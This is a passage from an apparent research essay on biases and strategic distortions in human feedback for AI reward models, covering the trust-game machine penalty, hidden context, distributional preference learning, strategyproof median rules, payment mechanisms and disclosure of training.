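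This could plausibly happen in driving. Suppose a company trains a driving system on records of how people drive around its driverless cars, many of them empty. If people cut in front of these cars more than they would in front of each other, and the records don't distinguish driverless cars from human-driven ones, the system may learn that drivers care little about delaying others, and would then cut in front of cars with people in them.

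### Raters who have no money to divide

The trust game is much less relevant to people who compare a language model's answers. A labeler earns the same whichever answer they pick, and the machine earns nothing either way. Both payoffs therefore cancel in the formula, and $w$ toward the machine drops out of the comparison. How selfishly a labeler would treat an AI in a trust game can't directly affect the result.

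Labelers also aren't usually reporting what they want for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers ask labelers how well an answer meets a standard such as helpfulness, harmlessness or truthfulness. The researchers compare this to judging whether something is good of its kind. A labeler can recognize a good answer to a question about golf without caring about golf, and a selfish labeler can likewise recognize a considerate answer.

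Researchers often treat preferences as a stand-in for values. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites a review in which 82% of the work examined did this. Data from labelers are evidence of how people apply a standard, and inferring what those people value requires a further step.

A labeler's social preferences can still matter when an answer affects other people. In the earlier example of the car with a faulty gearbox, the seller and the buyer are both human, so the relevant weight is the one people give other people. It would be lower only if labelers felt less responsible for what a machine writes, which the trust game doesn't test. Ordinary users have more at stake than labelers. A user who picks the more ruthless of two negotiation emails may profit from it, but the recipient is usually still human.

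Attitudes to machines could also enter the ratings because people may hold an AI assistant to a different standard from a person. They might prefer an assistant that answers insults with endless patience and never puts its own interests first, because they think a machine has no interests to protect. That would be a reasonable judgment about machines, but if developers used the same reward model to train the assistant's advice to people, the assistant might encourage an employee to put up with an abusive boss. This would be another form of the trust-game error, because it would apply to people a standard set for machines. Nobody seems to have tested whether it happens.

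## Reward models that take the person's situation into account

A learning system is less likely to confuse how people treat machines with how they treat each other if its model of human behavior includes the situation in which each choice was made. The trust game shows how this correction works and how easily it can make an estimate worse.

### Correcting for the partner

The simplest correction has four steps. For every choice, designers record who the person thought the partner was, who they thought would get the partner's earnings, and who they thought would watch or learn from them. Designers also collect a calibration set of choices made with human partners. They compare the two sets to estimate how much the partner's identity shifts people's choices. Then they predict what people would do where the system will act, applying the shift only if the partners there are human.

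In a formula, a person values an option at

$$\text{own points} + (w - \delta m) \times \text{partner's points}$$

where $m$ is 1 for a machine partner and 0 for a human one. American second movers had a $w$ of about 0.74 with humans and 0.24 with AI, so the shift $\delta$ is about 0.50. In log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of repaying), it is 1.76. Suppose another group repays an AI half the time. Odds of one to one have a logarithm of 0, so designers would predict that

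$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(0+1.76)}} \approx 85\%$$

of this group would repay a human. The margin of error is wide, because the American gap comes from fewer than 100 choices of each kind. The interval in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* allows anything from 75% to 93%.

The two sets of choices also have to be comparable. If people pick their own partners, those who choose machines may differ from those who choose humans. In Zurich, for example, students who had claimed more successful coin flips were more likely to choose the online form. Assigning partners at random avoids this problem. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) argues more generally that developers should control hidden influences on preference data instead of collecting the data passively. Designers should also collect the human choices before anyone mentions AI training, because Treiman's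 participants kept behaving differently after the training ended.

Work on AI judges offers a close parallel. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) combines a small set of human labels with a larger, cheaper set of AI labels that may be biased. A human and an AI can label the same pair of answers, which reveals the bias directly, but a person who makes the same choice with both a human and a machine partner may notice the comparison and change their behavior.

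### Trying the correction on other data

No published study seems to have tested this correction, or a more elaborate one, on the machine penalty, but the results from the United States and Japan allow a rough test. The table below extends the earlier calculation for Japanese second movers by applying the shift from the American trust game to other games too.

| Game and country | Cooperated with AI | Predicted with a human | Actually cooperated with a human |
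|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity, United States | 22% | 50% | 43% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, United States | 36% | 77% | 49% |
| Trust, second mover, Japan | 56% | 88% | 66% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Japan | 42% | 81% | 41% |

The correction improves the estimate for Reciprocity, where the log-odds shift shrinks to 1.26 because the partner gains 50 points instead of 70. In the other three cases, the uncorrected data would have given a better estimate.

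In Japan, the correction overestimates second movers' altruism. It raises their estimated $w$ from 0.50 to 1.00, which would mean they value a stranger's money as much as their own, but their choices with humans imply about 0.62. A calibration set from Japan would give a shift of only about 0.42 in log-odds, with a margin of error that includes zero. The American prisoner's dilemma shows that matching the country isn't enough, because its players, unlike second movers, aren't repaying a partner who has already cooperated.

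Designers also have to decide how the shift varies between people. The formula above assumes that everyone gives a machine's points 0.50 less weight than a human's. People might instead all give a machine's points about a third of the weight they give a human's. Both versions fit the American trust game perfectly, but the group that repays an AI half the time would repay a human 85% of the time under the first assumption and 96% under the second.

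*Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) comes closer to the proportional view. Its method for training robots assumes that context changes how much a feature matters but not the underlying preference. Someone who puts safety before speed may want the robot to avoid a hot stove but not care about a cold one. The method asks people comparison questions designed to separate a feature's importance from the preference, and 12 people successfully taught their own preferences this way. Similar questions could vary the partner while holding the payoffs fixed, though nobody knows whether people's concern for others changes with the partner as their concern about a stove changes with its heat.

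### Learning the human model from data

Designers could have a system learn the whole human model instead of choosing a form for the shift. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They simulated people moving around grids with rewards and penalties on seven squares. Some planned perfectly. Others were shortsighted, gave in to nearby temptations or misjudged risks, and half of them also made random errors. A neural network learned to imitate their planning, and the system then searched for the rewards that would make the network act as they had.

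Behavior alone isn't enough to separate what people want from how they plan, so the system needed a further assumption. One version was given 7,000 examples with known rewards, much like a calibration set, before it inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. Another started with a network that planned perfectly, then adjusted the network and the rewards together. The researchers scored each version by the share of the available reward a planner would earn by following the inferred rewards.

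| How the system modeled the simulated people | Share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| Learned, with known rewards for some tasks | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Assumed the best choice plus random error | 79.7% |
| Assumed perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Learned without either kind of help | 2.6% |

All five versions used a neural network that could plan only approximately. Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner that assumed people made no errors at all. This planner beat the top version in the table for every simulated person who made no random errors, even the biased ones. With overconfident people, for example, it earned 97.5% against 82.1%. But it earned less than 9% with some people who did make random errors. The researchers concluded that the network's imprecision reduced performance more than learning the biases improved it, which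 is true only for the people without random errors.

The method also assumes that people plan the same way across similar tasks. The machine penalty breaks that assumption if the system treats a game with a human and the same game with an AI as one task. Designers would have to include whether the partner is a human or an AI as an input, and they would need examples with both.

Recent work changes smaller parts of the human model. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies $\beta$, the assumed reliability of raters in the standard choice formula. Changing $\beta$ alone can't correct the machine penalty. If 34% of people repay an AI, every positive value of $\beta$ gives a $w$ below 0.43, the point at which repaying becomes worthwhile. But in a dataset that mixes choices toward humans and AI, a low $\beta$ for the choices toward AI would reduce their influence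 on the estimate.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes an older method by Gong and Zhang that infers a person's goals together with their mistaken beliefs about how the world works. In the trust game, the analogous belief is about whether anyone will receive the machine's money. Designers can't infer this belief from choices alone, so they would still have to ask people what they believe or vary who gets paid.

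### When nobody recorded the partner

Many existing datasets don't say who people thought they were dealing with. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's judgments but isn't an input to the reward model. They proved that ordinary preference learning then ranks options by Borda count, which is also a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives:

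$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of options. The count reflects how often people prefer an option but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot that can mention a grant for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 to the 80% of users with high incomes, who find it a nuisance, and 10 to everyone else. On average it is worth $0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 10 = 1.2$, but 80% of users prefer responses without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

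The researchers also proved that no method that sees only comparisons can always recover the average value. The ranking is still correct if the hidden context adds the same kind of noise to every option. A partner's identity doesn't do this, because it changes the value of only those options that give the partner something.

With two options, Borda count follows the majority. If a dataset mixes American trust games played with human and AI partners without recording which is which, the system will learn to repay as long as most second movers in the data did. Once AI games make up more than about 61% of the data, most second movers don't repay, and the system will learn not to. An assistant's treatment of people could therefore flip because a company had collected more records of people dealing with machines.

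Distributional preference learning tries to detect such problems by giving each option a range of possible values instead of a single reward. In one version, the reward model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability that people prefer $a$ to $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. Another version spreads the probability over a fixed list of values. The model also yields a figure called $r^2$, the share of the variation in value that the visible features explain. A low $r^2$ suggests that something important is missing.

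Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which raters had judged some answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. With the bell-curve version, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 when they combined the two without marking which was which. They then checked whether each reward model scored harmful responses to jailbreak prompts above harmless ones.

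| Reward model and training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional (list version), combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, scoring each answer near the bottom of its range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model did worse than the ordinary one until the researchers scored each answer cautiously, by the 1st percentile of its range. This caution works because the answers raters disagreed about are often the harmful ones.

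In the trust game, the same caution would backfire. Repaying is worth about 122 points to the person if the partner is human and 87 if it is an AI, while taking the money is worth 100 either way. A cautious assistant that didn't know whether its partner was human would score repaying at 87 and take the money. Designers could use distributional preference learning to detect that something about sharing depends on missing information, but not to identify that information or decide which value to use with people.

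### What a few extra questions can add

Two papers from 2026 show what else designers would have to collect. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that doubling every mean and standard deviation in the bell-curve model leaves all its predictions unchanged, so comparisons can't determine the size of the disagreement. They propose asking whether each answer clears a low bar and a high bar. Suppose the low bar is at 0 and the high bar is at 1, and an answer clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 50% of the time. On a bell curve, the 50% puts the mean at the high bar, and the 84% puts it one standard deviation above the low bar, so the mean and standard deviation are both 1.

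Trained on one dataset, a small reward model with this addition scored up to 82.1% on a standard benchmark, against 71.7% for an ordinary model and 73.2% for a bell-curve model without the bars. On a different benchmark, one version scored slightly below the ordinary model. The extra labels came from other AI models rather than people, so some of the improvement may come from those models' knowledge rather than the better treatment of disagreement.

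*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) studies anonymous choices between two options. A 50–50 split could mean that everyone answers at random, that two camps firmly disagree, or that nobody has a preference and the interface forces an answer. The paper proves that designers can't distinguish these cases from the choices alone. They can if they ask some people the same question twice and let others decline to choose.

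Asking each person twice would help show whether a third of people always repay an AI or everyone repays about a third of the time, which the trust game left unclear. Nobody would change their answer if a third always repaid and the rest never did, whereas about 45% would if everyone repaid a third of the time. However, the proof assumes that people's second answer doesn't depend on their first, and someone who remembers their earlier answer may repeat it to be consistent. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on artificial data. To measure the machine penalty for individuals, designers would also have to change the partner between the two questions.

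### Reward models for particular people and contexts

Other recent methods use information about the rater or the prompt to predict preferences. *MiCRo* (2025) combines several Bradley-Terry models, each for a different subpopulation, and weights them according to the prompt. The weights would reflect the partner's identity only if the prompt revealed it. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) fits a small set of reward functions shared by all raters and gives each rater a set of weights that add up to 1.

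In the trust game, the shared functions could be a person's own points and the partner's points. The average American second mover would then need weights of 0.81 on their own points and 0.19 on the partner's when playing with an AI, but 0.57 and 0.43 with a human. A method that stores one set of weights per person cannot represent this difference.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether a model can infer a new person's reward function from a few of their preferences. *PluriHarms* (2026), which collects ratings of how harmful AI behavior is, provides some evidence that such examples help. Personalized methods predicted ratings better than methods that averaged over raters, and a few of a person's own ratings worked better than a written summary of their values. But *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that the best current reward models still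 struggle when two answers are equally good in general and only one suits the user.

More data about a person can't reveal the machine penalty if all of the data comes from interactions with machines. Suppose one user follows the American pattern and another the Japanese one, and each repays an AI half the time. With humans, the first would repay about 85% of the time and the second about 60%. A personalized reward model trained only on their choices toward AI would assign them the same preferences.

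Personalization also reduces privacy, since some of these methods need to know which rater made each choice. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) aims to learn from a varied crowd without rater identities and still adapt to individual users.

### People as teachers

Another group of methods deals with training awareness. These methods start from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which models a person and a robot as players in a game. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the person has a reason to teach the robot.

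In their example, the person makes two office supplies, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to the person and a paperclip 0.49, so two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00. If the robot sees two staples, it will infer a strong preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 to gain about 4, much as Treiman's participants gave up a few cents to make an AI fairer. In 2018, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues found a faster way to solve such games that doesn't assume a perfectly rational person (*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

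A robot that assumes people are teaching it can draw the wrong conclusion when they aren't. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a robot that watches someone walk along a pavement and must decide whether walking on the grass is allowed. If the robot assumes the person is teaching it, it concludes that the grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed. But a literal person, who was just going somewhere, may have had no view about the grass.

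Milli and Dragan proved that in games where person and robot share the same goal, taking a teacher literally is never worse than mistaking a literal person for a teacher. A robot that takes people literally does at least as well with a teacher as with a literal person, because the teacher adapts to it. With a literal person, that robot does at least as well as one that expects teaching, because its assumption is correct.

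They also used data from 60 people who had walked through grids with three colors of tile, each either safe or costly. Some were only earning points, while others knew that a learner would see their path. The literal robot inferred the costs more accurately in both groups, although its lead in the second group could have been due to chance. One reason is that only 70% of the second group fitted the teaching model better than the literal one. In simulations with that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, so the mixture explains only part of its poor performance with real people.

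A more realistic human model might not have helped. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict behavior better and still be worse at inferring goals. If only one goal could explain an action, the action already identifies that goal, so predicting it better improves the model's score but not its inference. Designers who choose the human model that best predicts how people act toward AI could therefore end up with a worse estimate of those people's values.

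The guarantee may not carry over to bargaining with an AI. In the earlier ultimatum example, a system that ignored the one dollar of value a person put on teaching the AI estimated their dislike of disadvantage, $f$, at 0.37 instead of 0.20. If the system assumes the person is teaching when they aren't, it will estimate $f$ at about 0.03. The errors are the same size, so neither assumption is safer in this case. Milli and Dragan's proof depends on people trying to help the system measure $f$, and people who reject a low offer in order to make an AI fairer aren't trying to do that.

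### Relying less on behavior

Designers could instead ask people for considered judgments about what others should do. For example, a rater could decide whether two strangers should get 70 points each, or one should get 100 and the other nothing. The rater has no machine to exploit and no money at stake, though this means the judgment may also reflect what sounds good. The judgment shows what the rater thinks is fair, but it can't be converted into $w$, because anyone who cares equally about both strangers will choose 70 each for the higher total, however little of their own money they would give up.

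Such judgments may not be stable either. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, review decades of research in which people gave opinions they didn't really hold, or changed their answers with the wording of a question. In two datasets of ratings, the researchers found systematic inconsistency. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Repeated and reworded questions can expose unstable answers, but they can't detect a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the designers meant something else.

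Training on written principles further reduces the role of individual choices. In constitutional AI, a model evaluates answers against such principles, and its evaluations replace some human comparisons. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models that includes reasons for most of its guidance. Developers can use a document like this to specify separately how a model should treat people and machines, so they don't have to use anyone's behavior toward a chatbot as a proxy for their behavior toward people.

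Relying on general principles loses information about what particular people want, and it gives whoever writes the principles more influence at everyone else's expense. General principles also leave trade-offs unresolved. For example, a rule to consider other people's interests doesn't determine whether an assistant should give up 30 of its owner's points so that a stranger gets 70.

Someone also has to apply the principles, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that their doubts about human judgments extend to constitutional AI. AI judges have biases too. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, they favored supposedly human writing even more strongly than people did. To measure and correct such a bias, developers would again need human judgments.

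## Collecting feedback that people have no reason to distort

Correcting feedback after collecting it is hard, partly because designers have to guess why people answered as they did. For strategic feedback, designers can instead combine people's answers using a rule that gives nobody a reason to misreport.

Suppose three raters are choosing how formal a chatbot should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. They want settings of 2, 5 and 6, and each wants the result as close as possible to their own. If the developers average the answers, they get 4.33. The third rater can raise the average to 5.67, which is closer to 6, by answering 10. If the developers take the median (the middle answer), the result is 5, and it stays at 5 when the third rater answers 10. The third rater could change the median only by answering less than 5, and the first only by answering more than 5. Either change would move the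 result farther from what that rater wants.

The median provides this protection because it does not depend on how far the other ratings are from it. It would therefore still be 5 even if the third rater really did want 10.

### One dishonest labeler

Kleine Buening and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on strategyproof RLHF, apply this idea to language-model training. They call a method strategyproof if no labeler can expect a better outcome by misreporting, whatever the other labelers do. A truthful labeler picks answers with the probabilities that their real reward function implies, while a strategic one answers as if they had a different reward function.

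The simplest example in the paper has two labelers and two answers. As an illustration, suppose the first labeler cares only about accuracy and the second only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. A method that maximizes total value to the labelers will pick A, which totals 1, over B, which totals 0.75. But the first labeler can pretend to dislike warmth as much as they like accuracy. A then seems worth nothing to that labeler and its apparent total drops to 0.5, so the method picks B, which gives the first labeler 0.75 instead of 0.5.

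The damage can be much worse. Suppose one answer is excellent for everyone except the first labeler. A second answer is nearly worthless to everyone, though very slightly better for the first labeler. It is also full of exclamation marks, which nobody cares about. If the first labeler claims to love exclamation marks as strongly as the method allows, this claim can outweigh everyone else's preferences and make the method choose the second answer. Everyone else then loses nearly all the benefit of the first answer, for a tiny gain to the first labeler. Kleine Buening and colleagues use an example with this structure to prove that a single strategic labeler can make an existing method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, almost arbitrarily bad.

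The proof holds for any number of honest labelers, but only because it assumes that each one's preference gets weaker as their number grows, so that their combined preferences barely match the strongest preference one person can claim. One person would find it much harder to outweigh a hundred labelers with strong preferences.

### The price of a strategyproof rule

A feedback method is strategyproof if it never gives labelers an incentive to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labelers, any such method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible total welfare in the worst case, even with unlimited data.

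The proof treats RLHF as an election in which each possible answer is a candidate and each labeler's reward function ranks the candidates. If labelers can't gain by lying to the RLHF method, voters can't gain by lying in the matching election. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to deterministic voting rules that let voters rank the candidates in any order. If voters can't gain by lying under such a rule, either one fixed voter always gets their favorite (a dictatorship) or at most two candidates can ever win.

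Letting one labeler dictate the outcome and allowing only two answers to win can both go badly. Suppose there are ten labelers, and the dictator's favorite answer is worth 1 to the dictator and almost nothing to the rest. Another answer is worth 1 to each of the other nine and just under 1 to the dictator. The dictator's favorite wins with a total value of about 1, although the other answer has a total value of about 10. If only two answers can win, they may be two that nobody values. Choosing the dictator or the pair at random doesn't improve the worst case.

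This is a statement about the least favorable preferences. If the ten labelers had similar tastes, a dictator would do little harm.

### A median of reward functions

To get around the theorem, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, assumes that each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as an answer's length or warmth. It has four steps:

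1. For each labeler separately, find the weights that make that person's choices most probable. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the range of weights that the data can't rule out. More comparisons make the range smaller.
3. Take the median across labelers, one feature at a time, for every combination of weights within those ranges.
4. Score each possible behavior by the least favorable of these medians, and choose the behavior with the best score. This caution is the "pessimistic" part.

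The algorithm also requires that the system be able to combine any amount of one feature with any amount of another. Then only the sign of the median weight on each feature matters, because the system supplies as much of the feature as possible if the median is positive and as little as possible if it is negative. Suppose three labelers put weights of −3, 1 and 2 on length. The median is 1, so the system writes long answers. If the first labeler claimed −100 instead, the median would still be 1, but the average would be negative, so a system that used averaging would write short answers.

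With exact knowledge of the weights, no labeler could gain by lying. When the weights are estimated, a labeler who mildly likes long answers may appear to dislike them, and exaggerating makes that mistake less likely. The paper proves that this kind of exaggeration doesn't worsen the guarantee on the final result. It also proves that the most a labeler can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons per labeler. Quadrupling the comparisons therefore halves the possible gain, provided the comparisons cover the full range of behaviors that a false report might produce.

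The shortfall from the best possible welfare is at most on the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

More labelers reduce the first term but increase the second. Going from 10 labelers to 100 without increasing the second term takes 100 times as many comparisons from each labeler. This is an upper limit, so the true requirement may be lower, but a reward model built on a language model can have thousands of features.

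The assumptions are a bigger worry. Real features often aren't independent. For example, an answer can't be both as short and as thorough as possible. And the first term shrinks only if the median labeler comes to resemble the average one as the number of labelers grows. That happens when preferences are spread symmetrically, but it can fail when they aren't, as with the college-admissions chatbot from the previous section. Information about the grant was a nuisance to most users but very valuable to the rest, so its average value was positive and its median value was negative. A median rule would leave the grant out, however many users the developers asked. The paper contains proofs but no experiments.

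### When ordinary RLHF is already strategyproof

Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's choices without recording who made them, and it is less open to manipulation than methods that add up individual reward functions. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions, ordinary RLHF has the same effect on everyone's welfare as answering each question by picking a random labeler and copying their choice. The assumptions include that rewards are weighted sums of features and that training questions match the ones the model will face in use.

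If labelers always pick the answer they prefer, nobody can gain by lying, because a vote doesn't show how strong a preference is. But real choices are noisy, and people tend to pick an answer more often the more they prefer it, so a labeler can exaggerate a mild preference by picking the same answer every time. Suppose five labelers mildly prefer answer A and pick it 73% of the time, while five others prefer B just as mildly, so A gets 50% of the votes overall. If one of A's supporters starts picking it every time, its share rises to 52.7%. This effect is small, but it could add up if many people on one side did the same.

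This doesn't contradict the theorem about dictators, which applies only when there are at least three possible winners. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that chooses between two answers at a time. A real language model can write any number of answers, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the Borda count implicit in ordinary preference learning can reward misreporting. For example, labelers may gain by marking down their favorite's main rival in every comparison.

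Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that copying a random labeler can also lose almost all of the achievable welfare when a minority cares strongly about something and the majority mildly prefers the opposite. To see how often this happens, they calculated the results for four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The loss was limited in all four. But some of the 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers would have been better off with a model that chose at random. The researchers didn't test whether anyone would have answered differently under another rule.

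### Paying for honest answers

Payments can make honesty worthwhile where voting rules can't. The classic scheme, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, charges people for the losses their reports impose on everyone else. Suppose answer A is worth $3 more than B to one rater, while B is worth $2 more than A to each of two others. B should win by $4 to $3. The first rater could make A win by claiming it is worth $10 more, but would then pay the $4 the others lose, for a gain of only $3.

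*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) shows why such charges may be necessary. Without charges, groups usually gain by misreporting their preferences when a developer combines their reward models to maximize total welfare. For instance, a group can understate how much it likes one answer so that the trained model more often writes answers the group prefers.

Few people could say what a chatbot's answer is worth to them in dollars. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) estimates these values from comparisons instead. Payments based on the estimates are slightly wrong, but the most a person can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. The method assumes that the planner knows how reliably each person chooses, which nobody had measured in the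 trust game. Landolt and colleagues tested the method in a simulated electricity market where households shift their power use, a very different task from judging chatbots.

Other schemes pay raters according to how their judgments relate to other people's. In Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), *Carrot and Stick*, each rater compares one pair of answers and receives a bonus or a penalty. The scheme relies on the assumption that if A is better than B, a third answer, C, will beat B more often than it beats A. Suppose C beats B 50% of the time and A 27% of the time. A rater who chose A over B could receive a dollar whenever another rater prefers C to B, and lose a dollar whenever one prefers C to A. The rater would earn 23 cents on average by choosing A and lose 23 cents on average by choosing B.

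This method doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, which makes it attractive for matters of taste. But a rater earns the most by being honest only if the other raters are honest too and the rater's own preference is a good clue to the others' preferences. Someone who knows their taste is unusual would earn more by reporting the usual one.

Payments suit hired labelers better than the general public. For anonymous users, *Users as Annotators* (2025) suggests showing each person answers from two models, one known to be better, and treating a preference for the better model as a sign of careful judgment. This may filter out people who click at random, but it will also discount anyone who honestly prefers the weaker model's style.

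### Giving accurate raters more weight

A developer who can later find out which answer was right can pay raters in influence instead of money. In Hao and Duan (2024), *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, each rater reports a probability $r$ that answer A is the better one. The system later learns from customers' experience whether it was ($p = 1$) or not ($p = 0$), and then updates the rater's weight:

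$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}}\,\bigl(1 - \alpha\,(r-p)^2\bigr)$$

Here $w$ is the rater's influence on the combined answer, not the altruism weight, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly that influence falls. Suppose a rater believes A has a 70% chance of being better. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected squared error of $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$. Reporting 1 raises it to 0.30, and reporting 0.6 raises it to 0.22. The honest report always has the lowest expected error, so raters who want to keep their influence should report what they believe.

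Hao and Duan show that a median rule can fail when raters want the system to pick their answer. These raters will try to guess the middle answer and report that, while raters who want the result to be near their own view have no reason to lie. Whether a rule is strategyproof therefore depends on what raters want.

*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) proves that its rule's average error will approach that of the best single rater. After $T$ rounds with $N$ raters, the average excess error is at most $3\sqrt{\ln N/(2T)}$, but this bound shrinks slowly. With five raters and weekly rounds, it is still 0.27 after almost two years, and someone who always answers "50%" has an error of only 0.25. In a simulation, the rule did better than the bound and gave the best of five raters over 90% of the total weight within 500 rounds.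 But that rater's errors were at most 0.1, while everyone else's were at least 0.45.

The 2026 paper applies the rule to questions with factual answers, such as whether a road is congested. It shows that if the check is wrong 5% of the time, a rater's best report differs from their true belief by at most 5 percentage points. Hao and Duan also used the rule to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on reports about whether radio channels were busy. Those reports came from radio measurements, so the experiment didn't test whether people would be honest.

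No measurement, such as a road sensor's reading, can settle a question of value. If customers' approval decides which answer was right, the rule gives the most influence to whoever best predicts approval, even when customers approve of flattery.

### Do raters have a truth to report?

No published study seems to have tested whether any of these mechanisms makes human raters more honest. Such a test would also have to deal with raters who don't know their own preferences, since paying for truthful answers can't help someone who has no settled answer. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators did not notice when researchers swapped their preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should establish whether responses are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. Removing the most inconsistent raters in their data shifted average ratings by more than 13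 points on a 100-point scale.

Hired labelers may also have good reason to report someone else's preferences. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's researchers described an early RLHF project as aligning the model to their own preferences. Agreeing with the researchers less than 75% of the time counted against applicants for the labeling work, so anyone who wanted the job had to predict the researchers' judgments. This is reasonable if the goal is to apply the researchers' standard, but it makes the labels poor evidence of the labelers' own values.

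### Telling people that a machine is learning

Developers can safely publish a strategyproof rule, because understanding it doesn't help anyone cheat. They have a reason to keep an ordinary rule secret. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes how annotators act strategically once they understand how a system combines their answers, and people with a stake in a recommender's choices already try to steer it.

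A separate decision is whether to tell people that a machine is learning from them. Participants in Treiman's experiments rejected more unfair offers when they knew this, and they continued to do so after the training ended. A developer who wants to predict ordinary behavior therefore has a reason not to tell people, but one who wants to know how people think a machine should behave has a reason to tell them plainly. A refusal meant to teach the machine is evidence of how the person thinks it should behave.

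Concealing the training prevents people from deciding what to teach the machine or refusing to take part, though it is tempting because it works and seems to do each person little harm. Someone might not mind a shop recording how they haggle with its sales bot, but still object if an assistant acting for them learned from those records to haggle ruthlessly with other people. Concealment can also spoil later research, because people who discover it have less reason to believe later instructions. A notice that hardly anyone reads is only slightly better, because it lets the developer collect nearly ordinary behavior while claiming to have disclosed the training.

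Asking people for permission afterwards respects their choice but can bias the data. Suppose 34 of 100 people repay an AI's trust, and a third of the other 66 are embarrassed enough to withdraw their records. The repayment rate in the remaining data is then 44% instead of 34%.

Another option is to tell a separate group that no model will learn from their choices. This would be false if developers used those choices as a calibration set to correct a reward model. A more honest design would ask everyone in advance to agree to possible training use, then remind a random half of them during the task. Comparing the halves would show how much the reminder matters, but not how people behave when they have never heard of the training.

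### Paying someone the machine's earnings

Developers can also give the machine's earnings to a real person and tell participants so, which keeps them from believing that the money goes to nobody. At the rates Karpus and colleagues used, a partner whose trust the player repays gets $1.40, so 10,000 such choices would cost up to $14,000. Paying out one randomly chosen decision in ten would reduce this to about $1,400. It would also reduce the player's expected earnings by the same proportion, so the trade-off between the player's earnings and the partner's would stay the same, but people may choose more carelessly when less is at stake.

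The beneficiary has to be real, because inventing one would mean lying about the fact the payment is meant to make clear. Outside the laboratory, a true statement may be enough, such as a notice that a sales bot's discounts come out of the shop owner's income.

When a machine's earnings go to a human, people's choices show how they treat a human who is paid through a machine. Those choices are useful for estimating concern for other people, but less useful for predicting how people will treat a machine that earns nothing for anyone. Dvorak and colleagues found a small gap between how people treated human and machine partners even when a human received the machine's earnings, so the payment probably won't make people treat the two the same.

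### Honest reports of caring less

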